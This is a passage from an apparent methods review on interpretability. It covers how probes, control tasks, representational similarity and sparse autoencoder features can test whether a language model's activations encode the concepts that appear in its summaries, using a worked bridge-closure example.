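The weakest of the four claims about the bridge summary is that someone could decode its content from the activations. The standard way to test this is with a probe. Getting a high score from a probe is fairly easy, but it is much harder to show that the score depends on something the model worked out, because the words of the passage are often enough to predict the answer.

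### Turning summaries into labels

A probe predicts a label, so the researcher first has to break each summary into claims that are either present or absent. "A safety closure is costing local shops trade" contains at least three claims: something closed, the reason was safety, and shops lost trade as a result. Tools that check summaries for errors already work this way. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) splits each summary into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and checks it against the source document or the web.

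Most of these claims, such as "shops on the east bank lost trade", make poor labels because they fit only one passage. To train a probe, we need a claim that is true of hundreds of passages and false of hundreds of similar ones, as "a precaution against one harm caused another" might be.

The probe's label can record either what the passage supports or what the model's summary mentions. If the two always agree, a successful probe cannot show whether the activations reflect the model's reading of the passage or its choice of what to report. Researchers therefore need passages that describe a costly precaution which the summary leaves out. To find them, a researcher might sample ten summaries of each passage and count how many contain the claim. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a graded measure instead. It has models summarise each document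 in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and scores from 0 to 1 how far each topic is present at each length.

Testing this also requires a way to judge whether a summary contains a claim, and matching words is a poor one. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared methods for matching sentences from summaries of novels to the chapters they describe. Every language model tested did far better than word overlap or text embeddings, though the models' accuracy varied considerably. A language model is therefore the practical judge, as long as people check a sample of its decisions.

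### Fitting the probe

The researcher then runs the model on each passage, saves an activation h and fits

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the claim is present, w holds one weight for each entry of the activation h, and b is a constant. The probe gives a probability of 50 per cent when w · h + b is 0 and about 88 per cent when it is 2. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

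A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training passages. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fitted probes to activations from 15,090 annotated responses. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. With default settings, the probes reached up to 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.79 to 0.85 on new ones. When each activation was first compressed to 512 numbers, they reached 0.88 to 0.89 on new responses. Penalising large weights more heavily worked about as well.

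The test passages must differ in content from the training passages. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) puts all activations from one chain of reasoning in the same set, either training or test, because they are strongly correlated. For the same reason, two newspapers' reports of the Mill Lane closure should go in the same set. A stricter test leaves whole topics out of training, for example by training on bridge closures and drug recalls and testing on grounded aircraft.

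### Which layer and which token?

Different layers suit different kinds of information. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small non-linear probes to predict properties of a response before the model wrote it. Probes for the response's length worked best in the middle layers, while probes for its content, such as which animal a story would feature, worked best in later ones. Rathmayr and colleagues got their best results just past the middle of the model. Trying many layers is therefore reasonable, but reporting the best score on the test passages would exaggerate the result, since one of forty layers may score highest by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

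The token position limits what a probe can detect. In transformers that generate text, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If the instruction to summarise comes after the passage, activations within the passage reflect only reading, while activations at the end of the instruction could also reflect preparation for the summary. To separate the two, a researcher should probe both places.

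Probes often work better on activations averaged over many tokens than on those from a single token. Rathmayr and colleagues found this at every layer they tried. However, an average over a whole passage resembles a count of how often each word appears, so it is more important to compare the probe with a text-only baseline.

Once the model starts writing a summary, we learn little from finding the summary's words in its activations. After "A safety closure is costing", the activations must carry information about those words for the model to continue the sentence, so a probe could easily find "safety closure" there. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, measured how quickly this happens. They had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on different topics, transplanted activations from near the paragraph break into a run with a blank context, and compared the resulting text with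 the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The last figure is the weakest evidence that the model had prepared the second paragraph in advance, because it had already started writing it.

### Random labels

Even if the probe does well on new passages at a position before the summary begins, the activations there may contain little more than the passage in another form. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

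Their remedy, the control task, became the standard check that uses random labels. In the real task, probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on the control only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

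On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have done much of the real task by memorising words. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective, at 31.4 points.

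Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method because its random tags depend on word identity, which activations encode. The tags are meant to be unrelated to anything in the activations, so that only the probe can be responsible for learning them. Since the tags depend on word identity, low selectivity could mean that words are easy to read from the activations, and be a poor measure of how prone the probe is to memorising.

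Passages need a different control because each one usually appears only once. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels at random, retrained the probe and averaged over ten repeats. If the test passages are new, though, a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that applies to them and should score about 50 per cent, which almost any real result would beat. A harder control assigns random labels according to a recurring feature, such as the main verb, so that every passage with "closed" gets one label and every passage with "recalled" gets another, whatever the story.

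### What the words give away

An invented example shows why random labels are not enough. A researcher tests a probe for costly precautions on 1,000 new passages, half of which describe one, and it is right on 92 per cent. With random labels attached to verbs, the probe scores 70 per cent, because half the test passages have a verb from the training set, and it gets 90 per cent of those right and half of the rest. The selectivity is 22 points, which looks good.

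Then the researcher trains a classifier on only the word counts from the same passages. It scores 88 per cent, because reports of costly precautions tend to contain words such as "closed", "lost" and "until". The probe's 92 per cent is only 4 points higher.

The 4-point advantage could still be due to chance if the test set is too small. Suppose that, of the 1,000 passages, the probe is right and the word counter wrong on 70, and the word counter is right and the probe wrong on 30. The difference is 40 passages, with a standard error of about 10, so the true advantage is probably between 2 and 6 points. With 200 passages and the same proportions, the difference would be 8 passages with a standard error of about 4.5, and chance could plausibly explain it.

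The 4-point advantage shows how much easier the information is to read from the activations with a probe than from the text with one particular classifier. It does not show that the activations contain information missing from the text. The model computes its activations from the passage, so a good enough reader of the passage could in principle match any probe. A better text classifier might remove the advantage.

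In published work the advantage varies widely:

- *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for flattering answers with a classifier based on word frequencies. The classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe for one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another.
- Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the text of prompts and answers with the model's token probabilities and other output signals. Adding activations improved error detection by about 0.004 AUROC on a task where models recalled security identifiers, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. On the first task, the identifier alone had already given a score of 0.98 for one model.
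- *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of capability.

The large advantage appeared where the wording misled the text classifier, and a study of summaries could use the same design. In the original passage, the bridge closes and then shops lose trade. A matched passage could begin "Shops on the east bank had already lost a third of their trade when the council closed Mill Lane bridge". Its words are nearly the same, but the closure no longer explains the loss. A classifier that only counts words should score close to 50 per cent on such pairs. If the probe still scores near 92 per cent, the activations contain the causal relation in an accessible form. If it falls to 50 per cent, the original score came from vocabulary.

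*Why2Speak* reports that probes beat a text classifier only modestly before a model had reasoned about whether to act, but by much more afterwards. A model that summarises without reasoning first may be closer to the earlier case, with little in its activations that isn't already obvious from the prompt.

Another control is to repeat the procedure on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Its activations still vary with the words and their order. If a probe on the untrained model scored 87 per cent in the invented example, most of the original 92 per cent would not depend on anything the model had learned. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which limiting the probe's training data helped to separate trained representations from random ones, presumably because a probe can use an untrained model's activations to memorise examples, but they contain fewer useful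 regularities.

### Comparing passages without labels

Choosing a claim in advance requires a person to guess which concept matters. Another method avoids this by testing whether passages with similar summaries also have similar activations. For each passage, it uses the model's activation and an embedding of the summary, which is a list of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the summary's text.

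Representational similarity analysis starts by measuring how far apart every two passages are. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, define the distance as

D_ij = 1 − corr(h_i, h_j)

where h_i and h_j are the activations for passages i and j. The same formula gives the distances between summary embeddings. The final score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if the pairs that are close in one set are also close in the other.

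Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure. Let X hold the activations and Y the summary embeddings, with one row per passage and the average of each column subtracted. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly scaling either space does not change it. We can therefore compare activations and embeddings that have different lengths and unrelated axes. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses a version of CKA to compare a model's activations with embeddings of paired reference texts, and the same design would work with summaries.

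Shared topics can inflate both scores. Suppose four passages describe a bridge closure that hurts shops, a drug recall that leaves patients without medicine, the opening of a new bridge, and the approval of a new drug. Suppose also that the activations and the summary embeddings both group the passages only by subject. In each set, the two bridge passages are 0.2 apart, as are the two drug passages, and every other pair is 0.8 apart. The correlation between the two sets of distances is then 1. The closure and the recall are both precautions that do harm, but they are as far apart in each set as unrelated passages, so the score is no evidence that either set represents what they have in common.

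Wu and Khosla produced the same effect in a simulation of 20 points in five classes. They kept the classes in place but shuffled the points within each one. The overall score was still 0.93, but the score for nearest neighbours was −0.16. When they compared real language models on web text, the overall score was about 0.53 and the score for nearest neighbours was about 0.10.

Similar wording can also raise the score. Wu and Khosla also compared models on groups of 50 sentences that had the same meaning but differed in vocabulary and grammar. The agreement between models on which sentences were close together was still 0.50. Since the meaning didn't vary, that agreement must come largely from form. A summary usually reuses words from its passage, so its embedding would probably agree with the activations to some extent even if neither captured the gist.

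In *Encoding and Understanding Astrophysical Information in Large Language Model-Generated Summaries*, McCormick and Martínez-Galarza (2025) had GPT-4o-mini summarise papers about X-ray sources, embedded the summaries with a separate model, and checked whether each source's ten nearest neighbours had similar physical measurements. On a purity scale where 1 is perfect, the score for the slope of the X-ray spectrum was 0.82 with a simple prompt and 0.94 with a more structured one, although the summaries rarely stated the slope. One explanation they suggest is that certain types of object tend to have certain slopes, so grouping summaries by type would also group them by slope. Their method could not show what GPT-4o-mini represented, because the embeddings came from another model that had read the finished summaries.

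A fairer comparison would hold the topic fixed, control for word overlap, and then test whether passages with the same gist are closer together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that superposition can distort standard alignment scores, so a low score is not conclusive either.

### Probing a model that reads a summary

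The strongest results on summaries come from models that read a summary someone else has written. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 models 2,000 news articles, each followed by a summary that either kept strictly to the article or included a fabricated detail. A linear probe on the activation at the final full stop detected the fabrications with an F1 score of 0.99 on one news collection and 0.97 on the other. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed fabrications and false alarms. Measures of word overlap scored about 0.15 lower.

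Those scores may overstate the probe's performance. A GPT-4.1 model wrote both kinds of summary under different prompts, and text written to include a fabrication may have a recognisable style. The baselines measured overlap, unfamiliar names, similarity and attention, but none was a classifier trained on the summary's words. The probe's F1 score was 0.75 on stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, for example by having a bald character go for a haircut.

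Rathmayr and colleagues used errors that models had made naturally and human annotators had marked. Across four models that read the responses, their probes scored 0.77 to 0.84 AUROC on summaries, the lowest of three types of task. The same probes scored only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries from another dataset, so a probe for unsupported content can depend partly on the dataset that supplied its labels.

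Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the four models directly whether any part of each response was unsupported. Over all three tasks, the models' answers scored 0.42 to 0.73, while the probes scored 0.88 to 0.89. The activations evidently contained information separating supported from unsupported responses that was mostly absent from the answers. They used only one untuned prompt, so better prompts might narrow the difference.

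These probes detect whether a summary fits its source, but they do not identify the concept the summary expresses. The model under study also did not have to write anything.

### Probing a model before it writes

Pochinkov and colleagues came closer to testing whether a summary's content is present in advance. They had Llama-3.2-3B write long answers and fitted a linear map from its activations at each paragraph break to an embedding of the next paragraph. When they decoded the predicted embeddings back into text, the similarity to the real paragraphs averaged 0.55. Text generated without context scored 0.20, text generated from the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and text from the model generating the paragraph again with the full context scored 0.82.

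In a second experiment, a larger model summarised each answer as a bullet-point outline, and the linear map was used to predict that outline from activations recorded before the answer began. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but shared even minimal details in only 24 per cent. Much of the match in subject could come from the prompt, which usually names it. A linear map from an embedding of the prompt would test this, but the baselines for the paragraph experiment included nothing similar.

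Dong and colleagues found that probes could predict which of four animals a story would feature before the model had written any of it. The probes still beat chance when trained on one collection of story prompts and tested on another. Accuracy fell as the model began writing and rose again as it got closer to naming the animal, when the story so far made the answer more obvious.

Exact wording is harder to find in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. In all three models tested, the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on how common each token was. A short summary such as "A safety closure is costing local shops trade" is about eight tokens long. A probe might therefore detect that a summary will be about the cost of a closure without recovering the sentence.

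None of these experiments compared stable content with unstable content, the most important comparison here. Simply testing how well a probe predicts whether each summary contains a claim would be misleading. Suppose one claim appears in all ten sampled summaries of a passage and another appears in five. The activations before writing are the same in every sample, so no probe could be right about the second claim for more than five of the ten summaries. Stable claims would then look easier to decode only because their labels were more predictable. In a sound test, researchers would label the passages instead of the summaries. They would then compare how easily a probe decodes concepts that reliably reach the summary and equally common concepts that the passages contain but the summaries leave out.

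### Decodable but not used

A probe could almost certainly detect that the bridge passage mentions a month, because the passage contains "March", even though the summary leaves the month out. Such information can remain in the residual stream whether or not later layers use it. The probe's weights come from the researcher's labels, and nothing ensures that any later part of the model reads the activation the same way.

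Even a very selective feature may have little effect on the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety used an SAE to find features that responded strongly when one particular name was the answer. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name, but the model was still right on 98 per cent of the prompts when fifteen such features were removed at once. The most selective features also tended to affect the output less than moderately selective ones. This is a single-author study of a small, old model, and the results may differ in larger ones.

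To test whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on its activations. O'Neill and colleagues report that changing activations along their probe's direction raised or lowered how often a model hallucinated as it wrote. This is evidence that the model uses that one direction, which tracks unsupported content in general. Researchers would have to test a direction for costly precautions separately.

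## Do a summary's concepts line up with dictionary features?

A probe can only test for a concept that a researcher has already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of candidate concepts from the activations alone. A researcher can list every feature in this dictionary that is active while the model reads the Mill Lane passage, then check whether the summary mentions the same things. The comparison is easy to run but hard to interpret, because a good match may be due to chance and a poor one may come from flaws in the dictionary or its labels.

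### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of learned constants, and σ is a function whose outputs are never negative and mostly zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction d_j in activation space, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is the weighted sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus b_dec. Each dictionary entry is a direction d_j together with its activity z_j. Researchers usually call the entries features, though an entry need not correspond to anything the model uses.

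Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ_j z_j

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes total activity, with weight α. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, an SAE with more entries than the activation has dimensions could copy its input. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active entries at each token.

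In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time, on layer 7 of GPT-2. The reconstructions captured 89 per cent of the variance. If the model represents a concept only in the remaining 11 per cent, the dictionary will have no feature that matches a summary's mention of it.

Only the reconstruction term is tied directly to the model's behaviour, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. The sparsity penalty, which is based on a guess that the model's own features are sparse, causes several of the dictionary's faults.

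### How entries get their labels

After training, an entry has a number but no name. Researchers usually name it by running the model on a large collection of texts, finding the passages in which the entry is most active, and asking a language model what they have in common. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead show the labelling model ten phrases that activate the entry and ten that do not. The contrast is useful because ten reports about closures also share details that may be unrelated to the entry, such as a mention of a council.

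A good label should predict when the entry will be active. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model write five sentences that fitted a label and five that did not. They counted the label as correct if the fitting sentences activated the entry more strongly on average. This test is lenient, since the label "bridges" could pass even if the entry responds only to closed bridges. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, also require the entry to stay inactive on near misses, which are sentences just outside the label's scope.

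Even an accurate label may not identify its entry. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one description can fit many entries. If the label "closures of public services" accurately describes twenty entries, the claim that a bridge has closed matches all twenty, and nobody can tell from the match how they differ.

### Matching a summary to its passage

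Suppose the model gives a slightly fuller summary of the bridge passage: "The council's safety closure of a bridge is costing local shops trade." A researcher could compare it with the dictionary as follows:

1. Run the model on the passage and record how active each entry is at each token.
2. Pool the tokens by taking each entry's highest activity anywhere in the passage.
3. Keep the strongest entries, for example the top 40, after scaling each one by its usual level so that naturally loud entries don't fill the list.
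4. Split the summary into claims and have a judge decide whether any of the 40 labels expresses each claim.
5. Repeat the fourth step with summaries of other passages, to find out how often claims match by chance.

Here is an invented result for the five claims in the summary:

| Claim | Closest label among the 40 active entries | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge is closed | Road and bridge closures | Yes |
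| The council closed it | Decisions by local government | Yes |
| The reason was safety | Structural damage and inspections | Yes |
| Shops are losing trade | Falling sales | Yes |
| The closure caused the loss | None | No |

Four of the summary's five claims, or 80 per cent, match something in the dictionary's account of the passage.

Two of the claims match two entries each, so the summary covers six of the 40 active entries, or 15 per cent. The other 34 entries might respond to the month, the past tense, fractions or the style of local news. A summary is supposed to leave most of that out, so 15 per cent is not a bad score, but the summary is far from a full description of what is active. Both numbers depend on the cutoff. If the researcher kept 400 entries instead of 40, more claims would match an entry, and a smaller share of the entries would probably match a claim.

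When the researcher swaps in summaries of other passages, 60 per cent of their claims match the same 40 entries, because news reports often mention councils, shops and closures, and broad labels fit many stories. The real summary's match rate is 80 per cent, which is 20 points above chance out of a possible 40. In a single passage with five claims, that is a difference of one claim. If each claim independently had a 60 per cent chance of matching, at least four out of five would match about a third of the time. Over 100 such passages, however, 400 matches out of 500 would be far more than the 300 expected by chance.

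The 80 per cent score also counts all five claims equally, although the one without a match is the most important. It is the causal claim, which makes the story a case of a costly precaution. The other four stay close to the passage's own words, so entries that respond to "bridge" or "council" would be enough to match them. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for claims that reword the passage and claims that require an inference. They should also shuffle summaries within a topic, such as reports of closures, because a shuffle across all topics may only show that the dictionary can distinguish news about bridges from news about football.

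Pooling also discards the order of events, a weakness similar to that of word counts. If the shops had lost their trade before the bridge closed, the pooled list would probably look the same unless the dictionary had an entry for the causal relation.

### Dictionary entries as descriptions of documents

Jiang and colleagues used pooled entries on a much larger scale. They had Llama 3.3 70B read each document, took the highest activity of each of 65,536 SAE entries, and treated the resulting list of labeled numbers as a description of the document. They compared these descriptions with ones written by language models and with ordinary text embeddings on four tasks.

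The first task was to find differences between collections of documents. They tested this on film descriptions of known genres and answers written in known tones, and scored the top entries' labels from 0 (unrelated to the true difference) to 1 (the same). The labels averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. They then used the entries to compare answers from different AI models and found, among other things, that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. According to a judge model's checks, the differences proposed using the SAE were larger on average than those language models had proposed after reading the answers.

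The SAE also used fewer tokens. Comparisons among several models took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 or 27.5 million with the two language-model methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original took 0.7 million tokens with the SAE and 1.7 or 1.3 million with the other two methods. The difference was largest with many models because the SAE has to process each answer only once.

The second task was to find unexpected correlations. The researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE recovered the combinations, while a language model found them unreliably and could miss them when the order of the texts changed. In the third task, clustering, the researchers kept only the entries related to reasoning, which grouped solutions to maths problems by style of reasoning instead of by subject. The groups were fairly loose.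 For the three groups shown, a language model given only the groups' descriptions assigned between 55 and 75 per cent of the solutions to the correct group.

The fourth task was to retrieve texts with a given property, and the SAE generally matched or beat the alternatives. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding found a text that discussed loops, while the SAE found one that kept repeating itself.

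These results are good evidence that labelled entries carry information about texts. They also suggest why a correct summary might match the entries poorly. The entries tended to pick out specific behaviour, such as asking a clarifying question, while language models proposed general qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A one-line summary is closer to the general descriptions. The researchers also had to rewrite the labels of the top 200 entries before comparing models.

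However, the study was about the documents, which one model read and other models had written. It therefore doesn't show whether the models that wrote them represented the same properties, or whether the model that read them would have used those properties to write a summary.

### When a concept has several entries, or none

A dictionary can divide a general concept among several narrow entries. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE that learns separate entries for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. Larger dictionaries make such splitting worse. The same could happen with costly precautions if an SAE had one entry for closed bridges, another for drug recalls and a third for grounded aircraft. If a summary named the general concept, it would then match no entry, even if the model represented that concept.

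Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate how misleading it can be to compare entries one pair at a time. They score the similarity of two entries from 0 to 1 by how closely their activity coincides. If four narrow entries each take over a quarter of a broad entry's summed squared activity, each has a similarity of only √(1/4) = 0.5 to the broad entry, although together they cover it completely.

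Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In an example from *Tree SAE*, an entry for female names does not activate on "Lily" because another entry is specific to that name. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a result by Chanin and colleagues that explains why training produces such gaps.

Suppose a model represents precautions with direction w₁ and drug recalls with direction w₂, where the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. In this simple case, every drug recall counts as a precaution, so a passage about a recall produces the activation w₁ + w₂. An SAE with one entry for each direction uses both entries to reconstruct this activation, with a total activity of 2. Another SAE could replace the recall entry with a combined entry of length 1 that points along w₁ + w₂. It would use only that entry, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41.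 Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second SAE has the lower sparsity penalty, even though its precautions entry is inactive on every drug recall.

The review reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across many dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The measurement uses probes to decide where the general concept is present, so it has the same weaknesses they do. Even so, the lack of a "precaution" entry in the list of 40 is poor evidence that the model failed to represent a precaution.

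Dictionaries can also fuse independent concepts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes a small dictionary with entries for circle, square, red, blue and green. A larger one might replace these five with six, such as "red circle" and "green square", so that a coloured shape activates one entry instead of two. The Matryoshka SAE is one remedy for both absorption and fusion. Some groups of its entries must also reconstruct the activation without the rest, which pushes them towards more general concepts.

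### Dictionaries that change between training runs

SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

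Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted an entry as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average entry reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than 30 per cent, but the models and dictionary sizes were different, so neither figure is a general rate. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between, so the average doesn't describe a typical entry.

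The type of SAE made a large difference. In this comparison on GPT-2, stable entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable ones in at most 5 per cent:

| Type of SAE | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
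| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

So the most repeatable dictionary was the least complete. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the TopK entries were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

Unstable entries seem to matter less for summaries. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable entries did, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower activity. The automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable entries and 11 per cent of stable ones, and phrases for 4 per cent of unstable entries and 32 per cent of stable ones.

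When an entry doesn't reappear in another run, the region of activation space it belongs to still may. The unstable entries from different runs pointed in different directions but spanned much the same region, just as many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while entries for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A concept could therefore be present in the model without having an entry that appears in every dictionary.

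A researcher who finds a match for the bridge summary should therefore repeat the comparison with several dictionaries. An untrained network is a useful control, as it is for probes. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few entries were stable, yet automatic labels could score well.

### Entries that are active almost everywhere

Some entries are active on a large share of text, which makes them hard to match reliably. They appear on the lists for most passages, and a vague label on one of them will match claims from unrelated summaries. A researcher might want to discard them as by-products of training.

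Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue against this. They studied dense entries, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. When they removed the region spanned by these entries from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned hardly any dense entries. Removing the region spanned by an equal number of ordinary entries did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the model. Some dense entries have roles that no sensible summary would mention, such as tracking how far the text is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, promoting words with a certain first letter, or, in a few cases, helping regulate how certain the model is about its next token.

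One group of dense entries could be directly relevant to a summary. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense entries with nearly opposite directions that seemed to follow the main ideas of a passage, whatever they were. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The researchers pushed the model towards one side of a pair and had a judge compare its continuation with passages that had activated each side. For the most responsive pairs, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when those passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The researchers acknowledge that the direction may have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. But if its meaning depends on the text, one of these entries could represent the contrast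 between the closure and the shops without any fixed label showing it.

### Labels that describe inputs but not effects

An entry's label usually describes the text that activates it, but a summary is text the model writes, and an entry can affect the model's writing in ways its label doesn't cover. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an entry that responds mainly to text about business and competition but, when amplified, makes the model write about war. Together, the two topics suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

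In a test of whether labels predict effects, a judge received an entry's label and three sets of texts, one generated with that entry amplified and two with random entries amplified. The judge had to pick out the set that matched the label. Labels based on activating passages generally did worse on this test than labels based on the words an entry promotes, but better at predicting which inputs activate an entry. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points in some cases. Labels based on both kinds of evidence were the best overall.

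Liu and colleagues built an automated agent that describes what a dictionary entry responds to (its input) and what it promotes (its output). Among entries where both descriptions were reliable, the two meanings were not equivalent in 70.7 per cent of cases, which include related meanings as well as unconnected ones. For instance, they describe an entry that responds to "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". Language models made most of these judgements, but on a sample of 40 entries, two human researchers largely agreed with the scores for how input and output were connected.

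An entry labelled "bridge closures" might match the summary without helping to produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that entries strongly linked to their inputs were relatively ineffective at steering a model's text, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept. Entries strongly linked to outputs worked much better. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two entries with identical directions may never be active on the same input, and that two entries with unrelated directions may always be active together. Agreement on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on another.

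#### Reading an entry's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, test dictionary entries without using the passages that activate them. They multiply an entry's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token, which shows which tokens the entry would promote if it acted directly on the output. An entry passed if its top ten tokens were similar both in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if its influence was concentrated on a few tokens.

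On average across layers, 24 per cent of entries passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of each measure at one layer. The causal evidence is stronger. The researchers removed entries that had passed and compared the effects with those of removing similar entries that had failed. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, the entry that passed had the larger effect on its associated token.

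The other three quarters may still be meaningful. An entry for costly precautions, for example, would have no obvious set of ten similar tokens to promote. An entry can also change which positions the next layer attends to without promoting any recognisable word. A topic label based on such an entry's activations may correctly describe when the entry is active without describing what it does.

#### Training a model to name directions

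A trained verbaliser is a language model trained to label a dictionary entry from its direction alone. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert the direction into the activations of a fixed prompt and fine-tune the layers above to produce the entry's existing label. Labels from their best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, matched the reference labels for 52.3 per cent of new entries. The match rate was 56.1 per cent for entries with higher-quality labels and 80.5 per cent for a similar set of low-numbered entries, which this dictionary's training prioritises. Without fine-tuning, at most 2.5 per cent of the model's labels matched.

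The verbaliser's label can match the reference label and still be wrong, because the reference labels came from activating passages and the verbaliser learned to imitate them. A verbaliser label that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, either. For one entry, the reference label was about lasting and eternal states, while the verbaliser answered "forever", and the passages that activated the entry most strongly all did so on that word. A summary about an enduring friendship would match the reference label but probably not the verbaliser's. Whether a claim matches an entry can therefore depend on who wrote the label, so researchers should check that their result holds under a different labelling method.

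### Do the same features turn up in other models?

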